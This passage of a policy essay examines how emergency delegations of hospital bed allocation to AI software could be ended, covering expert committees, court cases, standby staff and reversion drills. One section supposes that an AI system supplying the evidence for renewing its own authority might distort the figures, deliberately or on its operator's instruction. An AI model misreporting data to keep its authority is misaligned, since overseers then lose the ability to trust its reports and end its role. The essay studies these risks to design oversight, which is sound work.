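An emergency can last for years even when outside experts, rather than politicians, review it. In May 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the international spread of polio a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert at the time. A committee of outside experts has met every few months since, more than 40 times in all, and has always advised the Director-General to continue the emergency. As in Israel, the measures under the emergency are short-lived. WHO recommendations to countries, such as vaccinating travellers, lapse after three months unless the Director-General reissues them.

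The committee's advice has not obviously been wrong. Wild poliovirus caused only six recorded cases in 2021, when ending the emergency might have seemed reasonable, but it caused 99 in 2024. But the aim is to eradicate the disease, and any remaining virus can spread, so there is reason to continue the emergency until the virus is gone. Similar committees have advised ending other emergencies, including COVID-19 in May 2023, so the standard they apply seems to matter more than a general reluctance to stop. If a ministry's order defined the end of an epidemic as the last infection, even an impartial commission might keep renewing the order for a decade.

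The World Health Organization's emergency committee has limited independence, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and national governments supply most of the data. In July 2022 most members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency, but the Director-General declared one anyway.

### Courts

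American courts have occasionally ruled on whether an emergency still existed. Congress imposed rent control in Washington, DC, after the First World War because of a housing shortage, and extended it several times. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), a landlord argued that the shortage had ended. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a law which depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, and that judges need not accept a legislature's obvious mistake about the facts. The Court doubted that the emergency had lasted, but sent the case back for the lower court to take evidence.

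*Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948) reached the opposite result. Congress had used its war powers to pass a new rent control law in 1947, after the fighting in the Second World War had ended. The Court upheld the law because the war had caused the housing shortage and the shortage continued. It accepted Congress's view of the facts and did not ask for a trial. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but worried about the reasoning. If war powers last as long as the effects of war, he wrote, they are "as permanent as the war debts".

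The two decisions are compatible in principle, since the Court in *Woods* also denied that war powers could last indefinitely, but they set different tests. Under *Chastleton* a judge decides whether the emergency still exists, while under *Woods* it is enough that some of its consequences do. An emergency delegation to an AI system would easily pass the *Woods* test. An epidemic leaves behind a backlog of operations and a shortage of trained staff, and if clinicians lost their skill at allocating beds because software had been doing it, the ministry could cite that loss as a continuing effect of the crisis.

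Courts also act slowly and only when someone sues. The *Chastleton* ruling came two years after the 1922 rent order at issue. Courts are more useful for overturning an obviously outdated emergency than for choosing the month one should end.

### Advice, binding demands and decisions that take effect

| Case | Who can end it, other than the power-holder | Effect of that body's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
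| US national emergencies since 1985 | Congress | None without the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses | More than 40 in force |
| Israel | Knesset | The emergency lapses if the Knesset does not renew it | Renewed every time |
| South Korea | National Assembly | The president must lift martial law | Ended in about six hours |
| Pennsylvania since 2021 | Legislature | The declaration ends | COVID-19 declaration ended within a month |
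| Polio | Nobody; an expert committee advises | Advice only | In force since 2014 |

The most useful distinction in this table is between bodies that only advise and bodies whose decisions take effect by themselves. If a commission only advises the ministry that the epidemic is over, the ministry can keep the software by doing nothing, but if the commission's decision ends the permission, the ministry has to persuade someone to restore it. South Korea falls between the two. The Assembly's vote bound the president but did not order the soldiers back to barracks, so Yoon was able to delay for three and a half hours.

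Because the system is software, the commission could carry out such a decision quite directly. It could notify the outside office that issues the system's credentials, and the office would stop renewing them without waiting for the ministry. The short carry-over suggested earlier would still leave time for the handover.

Letting a commission's decision take effect automatically is still not enough, as Israel shows. It may even make the commission more timid, since its members would share the blame if patients died after they had switched the software off. Givens's point about officials who repeal security measures applies to independent experts too. One way to reduce the pressure is to have the commission decide only whether the conditions that justified the delegation still hold, using thresholds that the legislature set at the start. The legislature would decide separately whether to keep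 the software because it works better.

### When the AI system supplies the evidence

With ordinary emergency powers, outsiders can often check what the power-holder says about the emergency. Korean legislators could see the streets of Seoul, and tenants and landlords in Washington could testify about rents. But an AI system that runs a service may also produce nearly all the information about it. The commission would then have to rely on the system's information to decide whether the emergency continues, even though the system's authority depends on that decision.

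This can mislead the commission even if the software works as designed and nobody lies. Suppose the law ends the delegation once occupancy of a region's 100 intensive-care beds has stayed below 80% for two weeks. Now 70 patients need those beds by the standards clinicians used before the epidemic. But the software is instructed to minimise deaths, so it fills most of the remaining beds with patients who are slightly less ill, and occupancy stays at 92%. The measure that should end the emergency now partly reflects the software's own decisions.

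Good results are also ambiguous. If deaths are back to normal, either the epidemic has passed or the software is holding it in check. The commission needs to know what would happen without the software, and it can't learn that from any record of the software's performance. The ministry can use either result to justify renewal, citing high deaths as evidence that the danger continues or low deaths as evidence that the system works. Running some hospitals without the software for a while would provide better evidence, at some risk to patients.

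A system could also distort the figures deliberately, or its operator could instruct it to. A commission can take the same precautions against this as against honest error. The legislature should choose measures that predate the software and that it cannot easily influence, such as positive laboratory tests or ambulance calls, and record their normal levels at the handover. Hospitals should send those figures directly to the commission.

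The commission can also have independent clinicians check a sample of patient files. Suppose the software classifies 90% of intensive-care patients as needing that care by the old standard, but clinicians who read 100 randomly chosen files find that only 65 of the patients do. The margin of error on a sample of that size is about nine percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. At 15 minutes a file, the review takes 25 hours, which is little time compared with the harm a wrong decision could do. But the check works only if people wrote the files. If the software also drafts the clinical notes, the reviewers have to examine patients.

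### Proposals for emergencies caused by AI

In the autumn of 2026, two American proposals addressed how to end an AI emergency. Both concern government power over AI, not decisions that a government has handed to AI. They are still relevant because a governor who can shut down AI systems during an emergency has the same interest as any other power-holder in deciding when the emergency ends.

An October commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that states should write the rules for AI emergencies before the first one occurs. Many state laws define disasters broadly enough to cover AI incidents and let the governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and several legislatures set new limits. The commentary criticizes those reforms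 as reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

The commentary proposes requiring governors to have objective findings before they declare an AI emergency, possibly from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. A declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the law would list the powers the governor could use.

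This assigns the first two roles well, because the governor starts the emergency and the legislature has to agree to continue it. The third role is less secure. The commentary suggests independent findings for the original declaration but does not specify who should supply the fresh evidence for a renewal, so a governor's own staff could prepare it. The technical body is independent of the company but may not be independent of the governor. In an emergency delegation, the evidence would have to come from people who answer to neither the ministry nor its supplier.

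California's recommendations, which came in November after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. A state agency wrote them in consultation with four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The shutdown power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to pass a law to create this power.

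UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would require officials to rescind an emergency order once the imminent danger had passed. Officials could issue an order on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After the order was rescinded, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened.

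The rule for lifting a shutdown order sets a standard but no date, much like the rule for COVIDSafe. The officials who issued the order would presumably also decide when the danger had passed. Court review is a better check here than it would be for an emergency delegation, because a developer loses money every day its model is off and can afford to sue. When software keeps assigning beds after an epidemic, the people affected are clinicians who no longer make that decision and patients who may never know that anything changed, and few of them would go to court.

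Federal officials have already used a similar power with no outside body to end it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. It fully rescinded the controls by the end of the month, after members of Congress had demanded to know their legal basis and a technology firm had sued. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department reserved the right to revisit the matter. So power-holders do sometimes give up a power when someone with influence objects, but here the department kept the choice of when to end the controls and whether to bring them back.

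### Who hires the people who check

California's recommendations focus more on evidence than on lifting orders. Licensed independent organisations would test models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings. The difficulty is that AI companies now choose their own evaluators and deal with them directly. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want to keep working with them.

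Laws that California passed in September address the more obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These rules don't remove the pressure Saurous described, which comes from hoping for the next contract. The November recommendations therefore ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself, and to revoke the licences of auditors that are not independent enough.

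A ministry that hired the clinicians who check its bed data would create the same pressure. The legislature or a national audit office could choose and pay them instead, for a fixed term that continues even if the emergency ends. The clinicians would still need the ministry's cooperation to enter the wards and see the files. A power-holder that wants to keep its authority can delay that access, so the law should penalize delay. For example, the delegation could end automatically if the commission has not received the records within 14 days of asking for them.

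## Keeping people able to do the task

Suppose an independent commission finds that the epidemic is over, and the outside office stops renewing the credentials of the software that assigns hospital beds. Somebody still has to find a bed for the next patient who needs intensive care. Standby capacity is the people, tools and information that an organisation keeps ready to take over the task. It can be hot, warm or cold, terms that engineers use for backup computer systems.

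In hot standby, people do part of the real work every day without the AI system. For example, clinicians might keep allocating beds in three of a region's 30 hospitals. In warm standby, trained people have other jobs and take over the task when someone calls them in. Cold standby consists only of documents, such as a manual and an archived copy of the old software.

| | Hot | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
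| Staff | Do some of the real work every day | Trained, on call, and practising at set intervals | Nobody; managers have to recruit or retrain |
| Tools | In daily use and independent of the AI system | Installed and tested, but idle | Archived, and possibly incompatible with newer systems |
| Current information | Arrives directly from the wards | Available through a feed that staff can switch on | As old as the manual |
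| Legal permission | Staff already decide some cases | A standing order takes effect when managers call staff in | Needs a new order |
| Likely time to take over | Hours | Days | Months |

A standby arrangement works only if every part of it is ready. Clinicians who practise every month can't take over quickly if the ministry has let the old bed register go out of date. Legal permission is probably the easiest part to overlook. If clinicians need a ministry order before they may allocate beds again, the ministry can delay their return by not issuing one. The law that creates the delegation can prevent this by restoring the clinicians' authority automatically on the day the software's permission ends.

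A person who approves the AI system's choices on a screen is not on hot standby, because approving a choice is different from making one. Three hospitals out of 30 keep only about a tenth of the clinicians in practice. These hospitals matter mainly because their clinicians can teach the rest, and without them the region would have nobody to start the teaching. If each practised clinician can bring two colleagues up to standard in a month, the share who can do the task rises from 10% to 30% after one month and 90% after two.

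Hot standby is hardest to provide at the start of a crisis, because a ministry with clinicians to spare might not need the software. A ministry short of clinicians could begin with warm standby and return a few hospitals to human allocation as patient numbers fall.

### Why a backup looks like waste

Standby costs money every month but is useful only when something goes wrong. Suppose a ministry spends €100,000 a month on it, and the chance of needing it in any given month is 1%. The chance of not using it for a whole year is about 89% (0.99¹²), and the chance of not using it for five years, at a total cost of €6 million, is about 55%. The spending is still worthwhile if having no standby would cost more than €10 million each time the ministry needed it, but an auditor who looks at any single year will usually find that the team was not used.

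This calculation counts standby only as insurance against software failure. Keeping people on standby also leaves legislators free to refuse a renewal, even in years when the software runs perfectly. The ministry's accounts don't include this benefit, and a ministry that wants to keep the software may not see it as one.

The United States gave up a national backup in this way. The Coast Guard ran LORAN-C, a radio navigation system, from ground stations, but ships and aircraft had come to rely on GPS, whose satellite signals are weak and fairly easy to jam. In 2001 a Transportation Department research centre warned about this and suggested LORAN as a backup, according to Government Executive (2008). In February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, chose an upgraded version called eLoran as the backup.

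A year later the new administration proposed closing the system. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) reported that the department expected to save $36 million in the 2010 fiscal year and $190 million over five years. The Coast Guard had already upgraded 19 of the 24 stations with modern electronics, and the department was still studying whether GPS needed a backup. In January 2009, an independent team it had commissioned with the Transportation Department had unanimously concluded that it did. According to Professional Mariner, the team advised making eLoran the national backup and keeping the LORAN-C infrastructure until eLoran was fully running.

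When Congress allowed the shutdown in October 2009, it required two certifications as a safeguard. The Coast Guard had to certify that ending the signal would not harm the safety of navigation at sea, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that nobody needed the infrastructure as a backup to GPS. Both did so, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) announced that the shutdown would start on about 8 February. Less than two years earlier, Homeland Security had chosen a system built on that infrastructure as the backup.

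The LORAN-C closure may have been reasonable, since a backup can be worth less than it costs. But the department that certified the backup as unnecessary also stood to benefit in its own budget, and Congress did not require the independent team to agree. A House committee reopened the question at a hearing four years after the shutdown, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a US government history. To protect standby clinicians from budget cuts, a legislature could fund them separately from the ministry and require the terminating body's consent before anyone disbands them.

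### Three handovers reversed in 2020

During the pandemic, several organisations relied on automation for work that people could not do in the usual way. In three well-known cases, they returned at least partly to human judgement. The effort this took depended on what they had kept.

The fastest reversal was in England, where the government had cancelled the summer's school exams. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, applied a statistical model to make grades consistent between schools. The model was much simpler than a modern AI system, but it determined the results. A-level students received their grades on 13 August, and the process had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Four days later, after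 protests, Ofqual announced it would award grades "on the basis of what teachers submitted".

Ofqual could switch to teachers' grades so quickly because teachers had already graded every student. No school had to reassess anyone, and the exam boards only had to replace one stored grade with another. If Ofqual had used only past results in its model and never asked teachers for grades, it would have had to collect hundreds of thousands of judgements in August while students waited for university places.

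The reversal did not fully restore the teachers' decisions. Under the official guidance, *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), a student received the teachers' grade only if it was higher than the calculated one. No grade could fall, so overall results rose. A corrected grade also could not recover a university place that had since gone to someone else.

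It was also unclear who had the authority to reverse course. At a UK Parliament hearing, an MP noted that the Department for Education had described the reversal as Ofqual's decision, one "that the Department agreed with". He asked the regulator's chair, Roger Taylor, which body had the legal authority for each of the main decisions. This uncertainty did little damage because both bodies wanted the reversal. If one had objected, settling the dispute could have taken longer than the four days the reversal took.

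YouTube still had its reviewers, but they could not come to work. Software already found most of the videos that broke YouTube's rules, and reviewers judged many of them before removal. When the company sent its reviewers home in the spring of 2020, it let the software remove more videos by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the second quarter as the first full quarter under this arrangement.

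| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, which reports that reinstatements rose to about four times the first-quarter level. Appeals rose only slightly faster than removals, from 27 to 29 per thousand videos removed, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half. The software was therefore probably making more mistakes per removal, although the figures count only mistakes that a video's owner appealed.

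YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the 2020 figure was about 27% higher than a year earlier but nearly double that of the previous quarter. YouTube also changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains, so appeal figures from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

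YouTube later brought back reviewers, who resumed some of the judging. By the second quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to about 4.4 million, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. The return to human review may explain the drop, but so could other changes over those two years. Software still flagged most of the removed videos first (93%), as it had before the pandemic.

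The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 and moved fully to electronic trading. The floor partly reopened on 26 May with fewer brokers, but the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular shares still worked remotely, and the opening and closing auctions stayed electronic (NYSE, 2020).

The closure also provided evidence on whether the floor traders had been useful. Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared affected shares with a control group over the same period and found that, without floor traders, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew. Other researchers reached different conclusions, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* calls the overall evidence mixed. If the floor does improve trading, the exchange has a reason to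 pay for it every day, which makes it a much more secure standby than a team that waits for an emergency.

The Service also reports that the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred before the closure. Ordinary automation had therefore removed most of the human capacity long before the emergency, and the reopening restored only what was left.

All three reversals came early. Even at the 5% monthly loss assumed in the earlier capacity calculation, the exchange's two-month closure would have reduced the brokers' ability by only a tenth. The organisations also had unusually strong reasons to go back to using people. Students and video owners could see the errors that affected them, and the exchange sells its trading floor as a service. Patients would rarely know that software had sent them to the wrong hospital, so a ministry would face less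 pressure to do the same.

### Running by hand after a cyberattack

Operators of industrial plants and power grids sometimes suddenly have to work without automation. These cases are a harder test of keeping people on standby, though they involve conventional control and business software, not AI.

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro discovered ransomware in its computer systems in March 2019. Ransomware encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The company isolated its plants from one another, refused to pay, and switched its smelters to manual operation, but had to shut several plants that press aluminium into shaped parts, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's.

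A week later most of the company was running at normal capacity, while Extruded Solutions, the division that makes the shaped parts, had reached 70–80%, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*. By 5 April output was near normal almost everywhere, though Claims Journal (2019) reports that billing and reporting were still behind. The first week cost the company an estimated 300–350 million kroner ($35–41 million). BTW Media gives a final estimate of 650–750 million kroner for 2019.

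The uneven recovery shows why an organisation should assess standby task by task. The attack hit the whole company, but some divisions barely slowed down while one lost much of its output. BTW Media attributes the damage to the plants' dependence on company-wide computer systems, including those that handled orders. Workers who can run a press by hand still need to know what to make and for whom, so the plants may have lacked information more than skill.

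On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off nearly 225,000 customers. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC and SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Because malware had infected the central control software, the companies sent staff to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. Power was back everywhere within three to six hours, according to an earlier SANS account.

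The Ukrainian companies had substations and breakers that people could still operate, and staff close enough to reach them. SANS warns that more automated utilities may not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way. A richer company with newer equipment and fewer field workers might have left its customers without power for longer. The restored grid ran under constraints, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal database from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, so the staff had restored only a reduced service.

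Both companies returned to manual work with existing staff who knew the equipment. Neither case shows what would happen if software had done the job for a year and the staff had moved on.

### How much practice standby staff need

Evidence on how often standby staff should practise comes from two kinds of studies. Studies of doctors who use AI give some indication of whether people keep their own skills while working alongside a system, which matters for hot standby. Studies of people who stop doing a task altogether are more relevant to warm standby.

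The best-known study of doctors is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps, and the clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, measuring the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

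That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The six-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain it either.

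But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more of the patients on their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

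The results of examinations that used AI support his doubts. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but if the software helps and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Some of the decline probably had another cause.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors scored 28.3% before and 27.2% after; three improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors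 rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

The trial does not directly replicate the Polish study, whose doctors were still using AI on other days while researchers measured their unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. But their trial cannot rule out a modest lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

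The Norwegian doctors performed about as well without the software as they had before using it. These results are evidence against projecting the Polish figure into the future. The six-month limit calculated earlier from Park and colleagues' rate for colonoscopy assumed that a similar loss would continue.

For hot standby, the Polish result suggests that working unassisted does not guarantee that clinicians keep their unassisted skill. The doctors still performed almost half of their examinations without AI, so lack of practice can't explain the decline. If the software caused it, the likelier reason is that they paid less attention after getting used to its help. Hospitals could have standby clinicians work without the software for several weeks at a time instead of on alternate days, and compare their results with a record from before the handover. The Norwegian doctors' long blocks of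 work are only weak evidence for this schedule, so a hospital would have to test it.

Warm standby staff may go months without doing the task, and psychologists have studied that situation for much longer. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who stopped practising lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when the studies measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed. If the loss is steady, these figures imply the following limits:

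| Share of training gains lost | Time without practice, accuracy | Time without practice, speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 25% | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 6.5 months | 13 months |

A ministry that wanted to keep 90% of its clinicians' accuracy gains would therefore need them to practise almost every month, while one that accepted 75% could let them practise once a quarter. Allocating beds involves judgement more than movement, so the main evidence does not cover it. An older review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), found that people lost more skill on cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than on physical and speed-based ones, which favours the shorter interval.

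Skill loss varies widely around these averages, and *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) argues that research has not settled how much skill people keep after a period of disuse. Losing half the gains from training is different from losing half of one's ability, and people with decades of experience probably lose less than recent trainees. The figures also don't show how quickly people relearn, which may matter more to a ministry that can give a week's notice. Managers should therefore treat monthly practice as a starting point and adjust it once they have measured how their own staff perform.

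One eight-hour shift a month without the software takes about 5% of a full-time clinician's hours. For 200 standby clinicians, that is 1,600 hours a month, the work of ten full-time staff. At €60 an hour, it costs €96,000, close to the €100,000 in the earlier example. Much of that money pays for useful work even in a quiet month, because the clinicians allocate real beds during those shifts. Reversion drills can also provide some of the practice.

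### When people cannot match the machine

Critics of standby teams can object that no affordable team will match an AI system's speed or volume. The remaining analysts in Project Maven, for example, could not return to the old method by working harder. If a ministry needs the software's full output, even a well-trained standby team will fail on the first day.

The reply is that people don't have to match the software, only to provide a reduced service that the legislature has defined in advance. Suppose the software handles 1,000 bed requests a day in a region. Five clinicians on duty around the clock, each deciding four requests an hour, can handle 480. The legislature could accept the following arrangement for the first weeks after the handback:

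| Type of request | Number a day | Reduced service |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency and intensive care | 300 | A clinician decides each one |
| Routine transfers | 400 | The patient goes to the nearest hospital with a suitable free bed |
| Planned admissions | 300 | Patients wait, for no more than two weeks |

The clinicians would still have time for 180 more decisions a day, which they could use for transfers the simple rule handles badly. The region's service would be worse than before, but the region would know how much worse, and could find out beforehand whether five clinicians are enough.

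Ukraine's grid and Norsk Hydro's plants both ran at a reduced level while they recovered, so operators can work this way. When YouTube had fewer reviewers, it could have done the same by removing only what people had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos online. It chose to remove too much instead, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That may have been the better choice for its users, but the company made it alone and under pressure, and a power-holder in that position will often judge reduced service unacceptable.

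A reduced service can still fail, for example when the AI system has raised demand. If the region now admits twice as many emergency patients, 600 urgent requests arrive each day and the clinicians can decide 480. The queue grows by 120 a day and reaches 840 after a week. Prioritizing won't clear it, because every patient in the queue is urgent. The ministry would have to arrange for more clinicians or fewer admissions while the software was still running.

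Postponing admissions also works only for a while. Holding back 300 planned admissions a day for two weeks leaves 4,200 people waiting, some of whom will come to need emergency care. A reduced service therefore needs its own end date, and more staff have to be ready by then.

The reply fails completely where the task depends on speed, as in the OpenAI incident described at the start. If software blocks attacks on a hospital's network within seconds, a team of people that takes hours may be too late, because an intruder could already have copied or encrypted the records. The realistic fallback is simpler automation, such as a fixed rule that disconnects any account after a set number of suspicious requests. The rule would lock out some innocent users, but people could understand it, change it and switch it off.

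Standby staff also have to be available if the software fails during the emergency. If the delegation was made because half the clinicians were ill, the same illness would reduce the standby team. Retired staff or clinicians from another region could fill some of the gap, but only if they already have access to the records and the legal right to decide.

If nobody can describe a reduced service that the public would tolerate, legislators could delegate less of the task, perhaps only the routine transfers, and leave urgent decisions with clinicians throughout.

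## Drills that return the task to people

The reduced service described above assumes that five clinicians on duty around the clock can decide 480 bed requests a day. The ministry could check this with a reversion drill, a planned exercise in which people do the real task without the AI system. It would switch the software off for a day, and real patients would go to the beds that the clinicians chose.

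Managers sometimes treat other exercises as equivalent, but each leaves something out:

| Exercise | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Managers talk through an outage in a meeting room | Whether anyone can do the work |
| Simulator session | Staff do the task in a replica, with invented cases | Whether the real phones, logins and records work |
| Shutdown test | Engineers stop the system and confirm that it has stopped | Whether anyone can take over |
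| Reversion drill | Staff do the real task without the system | How staff would cope with a much longer outage |

Many organisations have not taken the earlier step of testing a shutdown. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure.

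Clinicians could also choose beds themselves while the hospitals follow the software's choices. This puts no patient at risk and lets the ministry compare the two sets of decisions for the same patients. It is easier than the real task, though, because no ward calls back to say that the bed is already taken.

### What to measure

A ministry learns little from a report that a drill went well. It needs at least four measurements, and it needs the same figures for the software to compare them with. The results below are invented:

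| Measure | Result of a one-day drill | What the ministry learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 50 minutes to the first human decision, five hours to full pace | Urgent patients need a simple rule for the first few hours |
| Share of normal output | 410 decisions, against 480 planned and 1,000 by the software | The service needs six clinicians on duty instead of five |
| Error rate | 8 wrong placements in 160 checked, against 5 in 160 by the software | Too few cases to compare |
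| What nobody could do | Transfers to the next region, because only the software had a login | Staff need their own login |

The error rate is the hardest of these to measure. Eight errors in 160 is 5%, but a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 10% could easily produce that result, so one drill can't establish whether the clinicians are worse than the software. Twelve drills of the same size would narrow the margin to about one percentage point either way. Reviewers judging the placements should not know whether a person or the software made them.

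The list of things nobody could do is probably the most useful result, because it reveals connections that the planners didn't know about. It is also easy to lose, since staff work around a problem and forget it by the end of the shift. They could keep a diary during the drill. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used diaries to study knowledge workers who had to do without large language models.

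### How much notice to give, and how much to switch off

An announced drill shows what people can do when they have had time to prepare, which can differ greatly from what they do when surprised. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots through emergencies such as a stall in a simulator. The pilots handled the emergencies well when they came in the form familiar from training, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. In a later simulator study by Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who had trained on unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised a predictable set.

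Surprise drills can also be dangerous, because people may mistake them for real emergencies. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included the words "this is not a drill", and an officer who believed it sent a real alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. A ministry could announce the month of a drill but not the day, and use the same words each time to tell everyone involved that a drill has begun.

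A partial drill, in one hospital or for one type of request, is cheaper and safer than switching off the whole service, but it can't show whether hospitals are relying on the same resources. Suppose each of a region's 30 hospitals drills in a different week and borrows the same 20 standby clinicians. All 30 would pass, but in a real handback they would all need clinicians on the same day. The ministry therefore needs an occasional full drill, perhaps after several partial ones have found the more obvious faults.

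How often to drill depends on how quickly a fallback breaks without anyone noticing. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something disables it, such as an expired login, and that each drill finds and repairs the fault. If the ministry drills monthly, the fallback will be out of order about 3% of the time. This rises to about 14% with a drill every six months and about 25% with one a year. Engineers use the same reasoning to decide how often to test standby pumps and generators.

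### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have practiced taking over from automation for longer than almost anyone else. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. The rule followed a 2009 crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also encouraged airlines to let pilots practice flying manually on ordinary passenger flights when conditions allow.

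The evidence that practice maintains skill is fairly good. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual automated guidance. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did.

Another study suggests airlines may be practising the wrong part of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This implies that the hospital's drills should make clinicians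 work out which wards have room and which patients can wait, as well as enter the final decision.

All of this evidence comes from simulators. Accidents after an autopilot disconnects are rare, and airlines have changed many other things, so researchers can't tell whether required manual training prevents them. The industry assumes that practice that helps pilots take over in a simulator also helps them in real flights.

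### Hospitals without their records

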